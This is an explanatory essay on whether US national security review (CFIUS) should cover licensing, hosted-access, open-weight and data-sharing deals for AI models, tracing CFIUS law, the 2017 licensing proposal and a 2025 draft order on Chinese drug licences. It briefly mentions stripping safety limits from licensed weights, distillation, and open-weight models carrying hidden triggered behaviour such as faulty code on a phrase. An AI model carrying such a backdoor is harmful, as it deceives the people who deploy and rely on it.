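# Should Licensing and Distribution Deals for AI Models Face National Security Review?

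## What an AI licensing deal hands over, and what CFIUS can review

In a national security review of foreign investment, a government examines a foreign purchase of all or part of a domestic company and decides whether to allow it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, conducts these reviews. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it with binding conditions, or advise the President to block it. Britain and China have their own reviews.

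Lawmakers built these systems around the buying of companies, but artificial intelligence often crosses borders without such a purchase. Under a licensing deal, the developer of an AI model lets another party use it, with no change in the developer's ownership. Under a distribution or integration deal, another company offers the model to its own customers or builds it into a product. Under a data-sharing agreement, a company supplies data for someone else to train a model. US legislators have proposed more than once that CFIUS should review some of these contracts. Whether it needs new powers to do so depends on what the contracts transfer and what its current powers already cover.

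### Four sample deals

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that computers adjust during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further for new purposes, which can include removing the developer's safety limits. A developer that wants to keep the weights to itself can instead sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Four hypothetical deals, simpler than most real ones, show how much depends on whether the customer gets the weights or only hosted access, and on which direction the technology moves.

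An American developer might license the weights of its best model to a foreign cloud company, which would run the model in its own data centers and sell the service to local customers. This sends the whole model abroad as a file that anyone with access can copy. The contract may forbid resale or military use, but the developer has to rely on the licensee to honor those terms and to protect the weights from theft. If the licensee fails at either, the developer has no practical way to get the model back. The worry is that a foreign state could end up with a model it could not have trained on its own.

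In a hosted-access deal, a foreign firm pays to use an American model without receiving its weights, and the developer can cut off access. The deal still transfers some capability, because the firm can use the model's answers in ways that worry Washington, or collect them in bulk and train its own model to imitate them (a practice called distillation). The buyer takes on most of the dependence, since its business now relies on a supplier in another country and on that country's government not interfering with the supplier.

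An American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, adapts it and builds an app on it. Nothing American goes to China, and if the company runs the model on its own servers, its users' data stay on those servers. The concern is that a model can have hidden behavior, such as slanted answers on certain subjects or faulty code in response to a particular phrase, and nobody can yet rule this out by inspecting the weights. Many American products could also come to depend on new releases from a developer that answers to Beijing.

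In a data deal, an American company supplies a Chinese developer with a copy of training data, such as medical images with doctors' notes or thousands of programming problems with expert solutions. If the data describe identifiable Americans, a foreign intelligence service could search them for people to recruit or blackmail. The programming problems don't expose anyone's personal information, but they may improve the Chinese developer's model.

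### How CFIUS got its powers

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting states were putting their new wealth into American securities. The Congressional Research Service gives the history in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). According to a Treasury memorandum, the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment. The committee's job was to monitor that investment, and it met ten times in its first five years.

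In the 1980s CFIUS began to review particular deals, mostly at the Defense Department's request, but it had no power of its own to block them. When the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy 80 percent of Fairchild, a California chip maker, it gave up in the face of political opposition. Senator James Exon of Nebraska then set out to give the President legal authority to block such purchases. According to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006), his original bill would have covered "foreign takeovers, mergers, acquisitions, joint ventures and licensing agreements". The version Congress enacted in 1988, known as the Exon-Florio amendment, gave the President authority over "mergers, acquisitions, or takeovers" and left out licenses.

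President George H. W. Bush first used the power in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state aerospace company, CATIC, to give up MAMCO, a maker of aircraft parts in Seattle. His administration feared that owning MAMCO would give CATIC technology that it would otherwise have needed an export license to obtain. The case illustrates how Washington used export controls, which require a government license before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners, for technology transferred under a contract, and CFIUS for technology acquired by buying a company.

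In 1992, Congress began requiring closer investigation of some purchases by foreign governments. In 2006, CFIUS approved a deal that let DP World, a Dubai state company, take over operations at six American ports. The outcry led to a 2007 law that established the committee in statute and required it to report more to Congress.

The last large change came in 2018, when Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) out of concern over Chinese investment in American technology. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019), the proposed rule to implement the law, describes four additions to the committee's reach: certain real estate deals, some minority investments in sensitive businesses, changes in an existing investor's rights, and arrangements designed to evade review. An early version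 of the bill would also have covered some technology licenses, but Congress removed that clause. CFIUS's *Laws and Guidance*, the committee's own list of its rules, shows several amendments since 2020 on filing requirements, fees, military sites and penalties, but none that extends review to licenses.

### How a review runs

Most reviews start because the companies ask for one. Filing is generally voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), and companies file to get a "safe harbor," which leaves CFIUS only narrow power to reopen a deal it has cleared. A deal that nobody files stays open to review indefinitely, and the committee can start a review without the parties' consent. Filing is mandatory for certain deals for companies whose technology needs an export license. It is also mandatory when a foreign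 government gains a substantial interest in a sensitive American business, meaning that an investor in which that government holds at least 49 percent gets at least 25 percent of the votes.

The parties can file either a full notice or a declaration, a short form of about five pages that CFIUS assesses in 30 days. A notice starts a 45-day review, which Treasury runs with a second agency it picks for the case. The Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the foreign party. If concerns remain, the committee opens an investigation of up to 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. The matter then goes to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The formal limit for a notice is 120 days, though parties often withdraw and file again to get more time.

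In each case, the committee weighs the threat, meaning the foreign party's intent and ability to do harm; the vulnerability, meaning what someone could exploit in the American business; and the consequences if someone did. In the purchase of an AI developer, the threat might be the buyer's ties to a foreign military, the vulnerability might be the weights and the staff's knowledge, and the consequences might be what that military could do with them. Treasury has been hiring people who can do this kind of work. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes an Office of Research and Analysis, set up in 2025, whose scientists and engineers judge how easily a technology transfers and what a foreign acquirer would learn from access to it. The same questions matter for the weights license, but the office can take them up in a CFIUS case only if the deal falls under the committee's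 jurisdiction.

When CFIUS finds a risk it can reduce, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions such as limits on who may see certain technology. If it can't reduce the risk, it may refer the deal to the President, who can block it only after finding both that there is credible evidence the foreign party might act to impair national security and that other laws are inadequate to deal with the problem. The second finding would matter if CFIUS ever reviewed many licenses, because companies would point out that export controls already exist for technology transferred by contract.

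### What has to be true of a deal

This review process applies only to covered transactions, the deals that the law lets CFIUS examine. The definitions are in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as the Treasury Department set them out in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020).

The oldest and broadest category of transactions CFIUS can review is those that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, whether or not anyone uses it. No fixed ownership percentage establishes control. Under the regulations, important matters include selling the company's main assets, choosing new lines of business, entering or ending significant contracts, hiring and firing senior managers, and setting policy on secret technical information.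 In one of Treasury's examples, a foreign fund gains control by buying seven percent of an American company's voting shares along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. In another, a foreign company does not gain control when it buys 13 percent and can name one of seven directors, with only the usual protections for small shareholders. The definition also includes control through "contractual arrangements", so in principle a contract can confer it.

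A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever owns it. An entity can be a branch, a division, or even a set of assets that someone operates as a business for a particular product, without a separate company. A foreign buyer therefore cannot avoid review by buying the assets of such a business instead of the company that owns them.

The 2018 law added a second category, the covered investment, for stakes too small to give control. Several things must be true at once. The American company must be a "TID U.S. business", Treasury's label for companies that work with critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. The investor must gain at least one of these:

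- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to one, or the right to sit in as an observer;
- involvement in the company's substantive decisions about its critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data.

There must also be an investment, which Treasury defines as "the acquisition of equity interest", including an interest that converts to equity later. The stake can be very small, because Treasury refused commenters' requests to exempt deals below some minimum size. Many of its examples use four percent. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are exempt from this second category, but not from the first.

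The regulations have no entry for AI, but an AI developer could qualify as a TID business through its technology or its data. "Critical technologies" are mostly items on the government's export control and munitions lists, and technologies covered by new export controls on emerging technologies are added automatically. A developer whose products are on none of those lists might still qualify through its data. The sensitive categories include information on people's physical or mental health, if a company has collected it in identifiable form on more than a million people within a year. People tell chatbots a great deal about their health, so a company with a popular chatbot probably qualifies, though Treasury's examples cover clinics, mapping start-ups and credit bureaus rather than chatbots.

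### The four deals under these rules

The weights license has a close parallel in the regulations. In Treasury's example, a foreign company negotiates a license to manufacture using the "important technology" of an American company that builds armored personnel carriers. Treasury concludes that neither the proposed license nor the completed one is a covered control transaction, even though the technology is military and sensitive.

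CFIUS would have no authority to review an outright sale of the weights either. In another Treasury example, a foreign company buys only an American company's proprietary software, without customer lists, other proprietary information or staff. CFIUS cannot review the purchase because software alone is not an entity and therefore not a US business. The example, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, was still in force in February 2026. Weights are closer to that software than to anything else in Treasury's examples. The law would then treat a foreign purchase of the weights of America's most capable model more lightly than a foreign purchase of a loss-making company that resells access to that model.

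Treasury knew it was leaving this gap. When companies commenting on the draft rule asked for examples covering export agreements and technology transfers, it referred them to the separate export control regulations of the Commerce and State Departments. The division of labor from the MAMCO case was still in place thirty years later.

The hosted-access deal is even further from CFIUS's jurisdiction, because the buyer is a customer. In another Treasury example, a foreign company signs a long-term contract for the entire annual production of the armored vehicle plant, and that is not covered either. Such a buyer probably has plenty of influence in practice, but a large customer's influence is not by itself the power to decide the company's affairs.

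The open-weight app falls outside CFIUS review because CFIUS examines foreigners acquiring stakes or rights in American businesses, and here the American company acquires the model. The Chinese developer gets no stake or rights in the app's maker. Having American users does not make the developer a US business either. In Treasury's example, a foreign company that licenses technology to an American customer and provides remote technical support, but has no staff or assets in the United States, is not a US business. If someone bought the Chinese developer, its American users alone would not give CFIUS jurisdiction.

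CFIUS can't review the data deal because it includes no equity. This is a little odd, because the regulations do address data sales. A minority investment is open to review if it gives the investor a part in substantive decision-making, which Treasury defines to include decisions on the "license, sale, or transfer of sensitive personal data to any third party". So if a Chinese developer buys two percent of an American health company and gains a voice in whether the company licenses out its patient records, CFIUS can review the investment, but it can't review a deal in which the developer licenses those records without buying shares.

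These examples are strong evidence of how CFIUS reads its powers, but they do not guarantee how it would treat an unusual license. Treasury qualified most of them with the phrase "assuming no other relevant facts", and under the regulations they are for information only and do not alter the meaning of the rules.

### When a contract comes within reach

Four kinds of added fact can bring a license under review, and the plainest is that the deal also transfers a business. In the armored vehicle example, the deal becomes a covered control transaction if the foreign party signs "a contractual arrangement" to take over the whole vehicle operation, with its factories, customer lists, technology and staff, even though no shares change hands. The software deal also becomes covered if the buyer takes the seller's customer lists, branding, trademarks, domain names and internet presence as well. A joint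 venture counts if the American side contributes a business to it and the foreign side could control that business. Even a dormant operation can count. In one example, the vehicle maker is in bankruptcy and its factory has been idle for a year, but Treasury still treats it as a US business because the equipment works, the technology is current, and some key former employees have agreed to come back.

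A second route to review is through equity, when a license comes with shares that carry certain rights. In Treasury's example, a foreign company takes four percent of an American maker of critical technology and gains the right to be consulted on licensing that technology to others. That right is enough for review, even without a veto. If a foreign investor buys ten percent with no special rights and later gains the right to name the chief executive, the later change is a covered transaction even though no new shares are involved. This route matters in AI because large technology companies have often paired a license with a stake in the developer, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Had Microsoft been a foreign company, CFIUS could have examined the stake and, through it, the access to technology that Microsoft gained.

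Even the equity requirement is somewhat flexible. A foreign loan is normally outside the rules, but in Treasury's example, a loan that brings dividends and one of fifteen board seats is a covered investment because those rights are typical of a shareholder, not a lender. The regulations don't apply this reasoning to licenses, but it could plausibly be extended to a licensee that took a share of the developer's profits and a seat on its board in place of ordinary terms.

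The third possibility is a license so intrusive that it amounts to control. Suppose the foreign cloud company's contract let it veto the developer's other customers, approve its research budget and dictate who may see unreleased models. Those powers match items on Treasury's list of important matters, and the definition of control allows for contractual arrangements. But a "transaction" has to be a merger, acquisition or takeover, an investment, or a conversion into equity. The nearest analogy is a long-term lease, which counts as an acquisition if the lessee makes substantially all business decisions "as if it were the owner". Under Treasury's strict standard, a foreign company that signs a 99-year concession to run an American toll road has not entered a transaction if the American owner keeps the safety and security functions, monitors the operator and can terminate for breach. An AI developer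 that keeps its usage rules and its right to end the contract is in a similar position to the road's owner.

The last category is evasion, which covers any other "transaction, transfer, agreement, or arrangement" whose structure the parties design or intend to get around FIRRMA. On its face, this is the one category that could cover a pure contract. In both of Treasury's examples, however, a real purchase takes place: a foreign company sends money to an American citizen, who buys shares on its behalf. A license with a secret side letter that gave the licensee control would fit that pattern. A company that wants only the technology, and chooses a license because licenses need no review, seems instead to be making a lawful deal that the law doesn't cover. Because the wording depends on intent, CFIUS could try to apply it more broadly, but its own examples would weigh against that reading.

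The same sample deals look like this with a single fact changed:

| Deal | Added fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights license | The cloud company also takes over the customers, brand and staff behind the model | Covered: it acquires a US business |
| Hosted access | The customer buys three percent of the developer and may send an observer to board meetings | Covered if the developer is a TID business and the customer is not exempt |
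| Open-weight app | The Chinese developer buys seven percent of the app's maker, with power to end its significant contracts | Covered: it gains control |
| Data deal | The Chinese developer buys a small stake and a say in how the company uses its sensitive personal data | Covered as a minority investment |

### License-plus-hiring deals

Real AI deals rarely fit neatly into either column of that table. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the startup Inflection, along with most of its staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its models. Reuters reported a price of about $650 million, most of it for the license. Inflection continued under new management and shifted to selling AI to businesses. Amazon reached a similar arrangement with the startup Adept that June, and Google did with Character.AI in August. In each case the large company hired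 people from the startup and gained the right to use what they had built, without buying the startup.

All of these buyers were American, so CFIUS had no role. A foreign buyer would present a hard case, because a license on its own is not covered and hiring people is not a transaction. Treasury gives an example that combines the two, in which a foreign company sets up a new subsidiary in the United States, builds a plant, hires personnel and buys "the necessary technology". CFIUS's main jurisdiction does not extend to this kind of "greenfield" investment, because the company has not acquired an existing US business. A foreign buyer's lawyers would describe their client's new AI lab as a greenfield investment.

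The opposing examples involve someone buying a working operation in pieces. A warehouse counts as a business if it comes with its personnel, customer list, equipment and software, but not if it is empty. The difference seems to be whether the buyer gathers inputs from the market or takes a functioning unit from one company. In the greenfield example, the foreign company makes each arrangement separately. In a deal like Inflection's, one seller provides the technology and most of the team that made it, under arrangements that depend on one another. A research team that knows its own model makes up most of what a buyer can acquire from an AI startup.

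Some facts also favor the buyer. Microsoft's license was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using its models, and the startup kept its name and corporate existence. In the software example, customer lists and branding turned an asset into a business, and a license-plus-hiring deal may transfer neither. The armored vehicle contract, by contrast, covered the "entire" operation.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority answered a similar question in September 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the associated arrangements, was a merger under British competition law. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds. CFIUS would be free to ignore that reasoning, but it could reason the same way, because its definition of an entity includes assets that someone operates as a business without a separate legal form. A deal that moved nearly the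 whole team and a broad license to a foreign company would probably count as the acquisition of a US business, but a deal for a handful of researchers and a narrow license probably would not.

The evasion category adds less than it appears to. Critics of the American deals suspect that the buyers wanted to avoid antitrust review, which is not an attempt to get around the CFIUS statute. A foreign buyer could truthfully say that it had copied an established Silicon Valley structure, though emails in which its executives discussed keeping the deal away from CFIUS would be evidence of evasion.

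A buyer that doesn't notify CFIUS of a deal takes a risk, because the committee can act long after the deal closes. In January 2026 President Trump blocked HieFo's 2024 purchase of some semiconductor production assets of EMCORE, a New Jersey company. Kirkland & Ellis describe HieFo as Chinese-controlled. A court can make a company sell machinery back, but an AI team's researchers would still know how they had trained the model even if the buyer surrendered the license and deleted the weights.

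## Two proposals to send licenses to CFIUS, in 2017 and 2025

CFIUS has no authority over a contract that transfers AI technology but no business or stake in one. Two proposals in the past decade would have given it that authority for some kinds of technology. In 2017 a group of senators proposed that CFIUS review deals in which American companies share technology with foreigners. In 2025 a draft executive order would have sent CFIUS the deals in which American drug companies license Chinese medicines. Neither proposal took effect.

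### The clause, phrase by phrase

On November 8, 2017, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Dianne Feinstein of California, with eight colleagues from both parties, introduced S. 2098, the first version of FIRRMA, which Congress passed the following year. *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), in the Congressional Record, contains the text. One clause would have made it a covered transaction for a "United States critical technology company" to give a foreigner "both intellectual property and associated support". The clause applied to "any type of arrangement", naming joint ventures only as an example, and the only exception in the clause itself was for "an ordinary customer relationship".

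The words "any type of arrangement" would have removed the requirement that keeps licenses out of review today. The foreign party would not have needed to acquire shares, a board seat or control of an American business, and the deal could have taken place entirely abroad, for example as an American company's joint venture in Shanghai. CFIUS would have examined what the American company was handing over.

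A "critical technology company" meant any US business that makes, trades in, designs, tests, services or develops a critical technology. The bill's list of critical technologies covered weapons, nuclear equipment and other items already under government control, plus emerging technologies that "could be essential for maintaining or increasing" America's advantage over "countries of special concern", which CFIUS did not have to name. The definition does not mention AI, but a leading model developer would easily fit the emerging-technology category. Oddly, the test applied to the company and not to what it shared, so the clause as worded would have covered a maker of military sensors that gave a Dutch partner its scheduling software and some technical help.

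The company had to contribute both intellectual property and support, so a patent license alone would not have triggered review. Cornyn explained that the bill left transfers of only intellectual property to export controls, and that CFIUS would step in only when know-how, the "secret sauce", was transferred too. CFIUS would have defined "intellectual property" and "associated support". It would also have had to decide what counted as an ordinary customer relationship, because the bill did not define it.

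CFIUS could also choose to exempt deals in which every foreign party came from a country it had approved, based on factors such as whether the country had a mutual defense treaty with the United States or a good investment review system. It could likewise exempt contributions where other laws, in practice mainly export controls, already dealt with the risk.

Of the four sample deals, the weights license comes closest to fitting the clause. If the American developer sends engineers to install the model, adapt it to local data and deliver updates, it contributes both intellectual property and support. The foreign cloud company would call itself an ordinary customer, but it resells the model, and CFIUS would have had to decide whether a reseller counts. If the developer sends only the file and some documentation, the clause might not apply at all. The senators were thinking of manufacturing,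 where drawings are often of little use without people who know how to make the product. A weights file runs on standard hardware with little or no help from its developer, so the requirement for support could have exempted a transfer of almost everything of value.

The hosted-access buyer looks like an ordinary customer, and it receives the model's answers rather than the model. The clause would not have covered the open-weight app either, because S. 2098 applied only to contributions by American companies to foreigners, and the app's technology goes from the Chinese developer to the American company. The clause could have covered an American company that sent its improvements back to the Chinese developer and helped it use them.

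It is less clear whether Cornyn's licensing clause would have covered the data deal. A hospital group selling medical images is probably not a critical technology company, and a firm that writes programming problems may not be one either. CFIUS would also have had to treat a dataset as intellectual property. Cornyn complained that export controls do not protect Americans' personal data, but his clause was poorly suited to that problem.

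The clause might have worked better if a foreign company had made a deal like the Inflection one, because the know-how would have moved with the staff. But the help would have come from people who had left the startup, so CFIUS would have needed a definition of "associated support" broad enough to include them.

### Cornyn's argument

At a hearing on January 18, 2018, Cornyn said CFIUS should review deals that have the same national security consequences as buying all or part of an American company, according to the transcript, the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019). He argued that China was using joint ventures to get through the "back door" what it could not buy directly. By his account, state-backed Chinese companies pressed American firms to share technology and know-how, often as a condition of access to the Chinese market, and then reproduced the product at home. He said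 export controls would remain the "first line of defense", but they depend on lists, and Chinese investors had learned to look for technologies too new to be listed.

The chip maker AMD had already made a deal of the kind Cornyn described. In 2016 it licensed processor designs to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties, and the Chinese side later sold processors based on them. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put the ventures on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American firms may not supply without a license. AMD stopped helping, but the partner kept the designs it had. A review in 2016 would have come before the transfer, as Cornyn wanted. But Commerce eventually used its existing powers to stop the cooperation, and it could have used them earlier.

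James Mulvenon, who ran teams of Chinese-language analysts for US intelligence agencies, gave the hearing a more specific account of how export controls fail. In his account, an American company removes the 30 percent of a product that the rules cover and ships the rest to a joint venture in China. The company's engineers there still know how the missing part works, and everyone involved wants the venture to succeed. Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed out that the law already forbids the engineers to share that knowledge without a license. Mulvenon agreed, but said that in practice compliance depends only on the good will of the people in the venture.

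He was probably right about enforcement, and the same would be true of a researcher who knows how a developer trained its best model. It is less clear that CFIUS would do better. Its usual remedy is a mitigation agreement. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a draft Pentagon report that advised CFIUS to rely on such agreements as little as possible, because they are hard to enforce and too few people monitor them. CFIUS could have avoided this problem by blocking a venture outright, but Commerce can also refuse a license.

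### IBM's argument

Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, led the opposition at the hearing. He had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush and worked on CFIUS cases there. He supported much of the bill, including review of minority stakes that came with a board seat, but opposed the licensing clause, which he said would turn CFIUS into a "supra-export control agency".

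Padilla predicted that the caseload would rise from about 250 a year, already a record, to "many thousands or even tens of thousands". His examples of the added cases were a server sold with technical support to a bank in Singapore, a database license for a drug company in Switzerland, and routine trademark licenses. He guessed that fewer than 100 people across the government worked on CFIUS cases. Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, expected the number of cases to pass 1,000.

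Neither man showed a calculation, and Padilla's examples depend on the widest reading of the clause. The Singapore bank looks like an ordinary customer, and a trademark license does not have to include support. CFIUS could also have exempted Switzerland. But the bill did not guarantee any of these limits. Cornyn told senators that many transactions "would be exempted", although under the text CFIUS "may" write exemptions. Companies would have had to plan their contracts before knowing what rules CFIUS would write. Cornyn did have an answer on resources, since the expansion would start only after CFIUS determined it had the staff and money.

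Padilla's argument about allies was more substantial. By his figures, three quarters of the world's research and development spending in 2017 was outside the United States. If CFIUS stopped an American firm from licensing a technology that a Japanese or German firm also sold, China would get it anyway and the American firm would lose the business. This objection is strong for databases and servers but weak for an AI model, as long as no foreign company can match it. Hufbauer turned the argument into a rule that CFIUS could apply case by case. CFIUS would check whether an equivalent is available abroad and, if an American refusal would be useful only with allied support, ask the allies to refuse too.

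Padilla also thought the government already had the power it needed. Under a 2012 rule known as 0Y521, Commerce can immediately control exports of a new technology for a year while it seeks agreement from other countries. By his own account, though, Commerce had used the rule for only four categories of items, and it issued eight licenses for them in 2015. The Pentagon had not updated its list of militarily critical technologies since 2011. His evidence showed that the power existed but that officials seldom used it, which was close to Cornyn's complaint.

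IBM also had a commercial interest. In a written answer to Senator Tom Cotton, Padilla said most of IBM's business in China did not need an individual export license. A broad reading of the clause would have exposed some of that business to review for the first time.

Padilla also warned that a regulator "cannot just" say it is worried about AI and has to name a parameter or an algorithm. Another witness, Scott Kupor of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expected AI to be in nearly all companies within five to ten years, as ordinary as a database, and wanted Congress to define critical technologies by the uses that raise security concerns. A law that treated every company with an AI product as a "critical technology company" would by now cover a large part of American business.

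### What Congress passed instead

FIRRMA no longer contained the licensing clause when Congress passed it in August 2018. In the clause's place, the same defense authorization act included the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act required the executive branch to run a regular process, with public comment, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Commerce then had to control their export and, at a minimum, require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

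The new section met several of IBM's objections. Commerce would start with technologies rather than deals, so a company could look up whether it needed a license. After imposing a control, the government had to propose it to allied countries in the relevant international group, and reconsider it if they had not agreed within three years. Congress also replaced the undefined customer exception with more precise ones. Under one of them, Commerce does not have to require licenses when a company sells or licenses a finished item, with the technology that goes with it, on terms it generally offers to customers, distributors or resellers. A cloud company that licensed a model's weights on a developer's standard reseller terms would have a good claim to that exception, although Commerce could still control such sales.

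Cornyn also gained something, because CFIUS counts these newly controlled technologies as critical. When Commerce lists a technology, it controls exports and can also open small foreign stakes in a developer to CFIUS review. If Commerce lists nothing, both export controls and CFIUS review are weaker.

The bill's provision on side agreements became law in a weaker form. S. 2098 would have required anyone filing a full notice with CFIUS to attach any partnership, integration or other side agreements, including those on the transfer of intellectual property. Congress dropped the words about intellectual property from the enacted law, under which CFIUS "may require" the agreements. Treasury then made them a required part of a full notice. "Integration agreement" most naturally means a plan for combining two businesses, not a contract to build one company's model into another's product, but "other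 side agreements" is wide enough to include a model license. The duty applies only when the parties notify CFIUS of a covered transaction, so it would cover a license that a foreign investor took while buying a stake in an AI developer, but not a license taken alone.

### What Commerce has done with the mandate

In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 categories of technology that might qualify as emerging. One was AI and machine learning, with subheadings such as computer vision, speech processing and reinforcement learning. The department asked about foundational technologies in August 2020. It never produced a general list from either request, and in 2022 it stopped trying to separate emerging technologies from foundational ones.

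The controls that followed were narrow, and Commerce based several on agreements with other countries. They include controls on software for machines that assemble genetic material, added in 2021, and on software for designing the most advanced kinds of chips, added in 2022. The one early control on AI software came in January 2020, when Commerce began requiring a license for exports, to every country except Canada, of certain programs that train neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. Commerce used the 0Y521 rule that Padilla had recommended. The rule could work quickly, but this control covered only one kind of AI program.

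Commerce introduced its larger AI controls outside section 1758. From October 2022 it used its general export powers to restrict the advanced chips that companies use to train models. In January 2025, in a wider rule on AI chips, it also proposed to control some model weights. The rule covered closed models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold, and exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Export controls on models returned in June 2026 with an order on Anthropic's models.

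Padilla was right that Commerce had the power to control a model directly. But the compromise depended on Commerce using that power, and for more than seven years after the law passed, no company had to comply with a Commerce rule on model weights. The licensing clause might not have closed this gap, because CFIUS's definitions would have come from an interagency group that includes Commerce and the Pentagon, the same departments that had let the older lists go out of date.

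### The draft order on Chinese drugs

The second proposal concerned technology coming into the United States. American companies have been licensing large numbers of experimental drugs from Chinese biotech firms, paying for the right to develop and sell them. On September 10, 2025, The New York Times reported that a draft executive order was circulating among drug companies and biotech investors. Fierce Biotech's *Trump admin mulls 'severe restrictions' on US pharmas licensing Chinese meds* reports that the draft accused China "and other hostile actors" of exploiting gaps in America's open scientific and regulatory systems.

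The Bamboo Works' *Trump eyes curbs on Chinese drugs, drawing industry pushback* describes the main measure as mandatory CFIUS review for American companies that want to acquire Chinese drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would also have examined clinical trial data from China more closely and charged more to review it, and companies would have had incentives to make antibiotics and painkillers in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration eyes crackdown on Chinese drugs* describes a draft order that would block the licenses altogether. The accounts are compatible if the drafters expected CFIUS to refuse most licenses, though an actual review would have had to allow for approvals.

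CFIUS could not have done this under its own statute because, as with the open-weight app, the American company is the one acquiring something. A president cannot widen the definition of a covered transaction by executive order, so he would have needed another power, most likely the emergency economic powers that Hufbauer had mentioned in 2018, with CFIUS as his adviser. The order would still have used the committee's staff and methods.

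According to Becker's Hospital Review, the draft set a group of biotech investors close to the White House against drug makers such as Pfizer and AstraZeneca. The investors included Peter Thiel, Sergey Brin and some of the Koch family. Investors in American biotech startups make money when large drug companies buy what the startups invent, and Chinese firms compete for the same buyers. The drug companies want more sellers to choose from. At the 2018 hearing, Senator Pat Toomey worried that established businesses might use CFIUS to hold back a rival. The dispute over the draft suggests that this risk grows when review covers purchases of foreign technology, because every refusal helps some domestic seller.

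The White House said it was not actively considering the draft, and by late 2026 President Trump had not signed it. The idea moved to Congress and to a different program, the outbound investment rule, under which Treasury bans certain American investments in Chinese technology and requires notice of others. Congress had written that program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. In spring 2026 two House committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, asked Treasury to add biotechnology to it. According to the law firm Freshfields, both cited recent licensing deals as their reason. Laurie Burlingame, a lawyer quoted in Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow*, thought that adding the sector would probably not bring in licenses, because the act is about investments.

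Treasury's proposed rule of October 22, 2026 bore her out. It added biotechnology, defined to include ordinary medicines and vaccines, but the deals it listed were equity purchases, some kinds of lending and joint ventures (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). It again left out licenses, despite the government's concern about them. The proposal would, however, cover the "NewCo" model, in which investors set up a new company to develop a drug licensed from China (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*). Chinese drug makers told Yicai Global that they expected ordinary licensing to continue much as before (*Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact*).

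The Biotech Investment National Security Act, introduced in the House in June 2026 and in the Senate in August, would put specified drug licenses from Chinese companies under Treasury review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tracks 1 Enterprise Strategy*. The two bills name licensing deals directly, which S. 2098 did not quite do, but they would use the outbound program instead of CFIUS.

### How far AI models resemble drugs

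The closest match in AI is an American app built on a Chinese open-weight model. In both cases, an American company with no Chinese owner bases its product on something a Chinese company invented. The government worries in both that American developers will lose ground to cheaper Chinese work and that the country will come to depend on it. Some American developers would profit from a restriction. An order like the draft on drugs would not cover a license of model weights to a foreign cloud company, because that technology leaves the United States.

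The comparison with drug licenses fails for open-weight models, which people can get without negotiating a contract. A drug license involves a named seller, a price and often months of talks, so a reviewer has a deal to examine and a chance to stop it. Anyone can download an open-weight model in an afternoon under standard terms, without the developer knowing. Because a review of signed contracts would miss most of these downloads, a government that wanted to cover them would have to regulate the use of the model.

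Drugs and AI models also differ in their safety checks. A Chinese drug, like any other, has to pass American regulators before patients can buy it, so a CFIUS review would add a second check, for security and competition. No agency tests an AI model before an American company puts it in a product, and inspection can miss hidden behavior. The safety argument for reviewing Chinese models is therefore stronger than it was for drugs, even though reviewing contracts would work less well for models than for drugs.

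Licensing may also reduce dependence on China. In *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right*, Gerrish (2026) argues that partnerships with Chinese firms make American companies more likely to develop and manufacture the resulting medicines at home. He points to the cancer drug sac-TMT, which Merck licensed from China's Kelun-Biotech in 2022. Gerrish, a former trade official, was opposing Treasury's limits on equity deals, but his reasoning applies at least as well to licenses. It applies only partly to AI. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them if the Chinese developer disappears. But unlike a drug, which stays useful for decades, a model falls behind within months, so the company will soon want the next release.

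## The British law that covers licenses, and its definition of AI

British ministers already have a broader version of the power that Cornyn wanted for CFIUS. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, whose main provisions took effect on January 4, 2022, lets the government review a deal in which someone gains control of an asset, even if no company changes hands. Software and know-how are assets under the Act, and a license to use them can amount to control.

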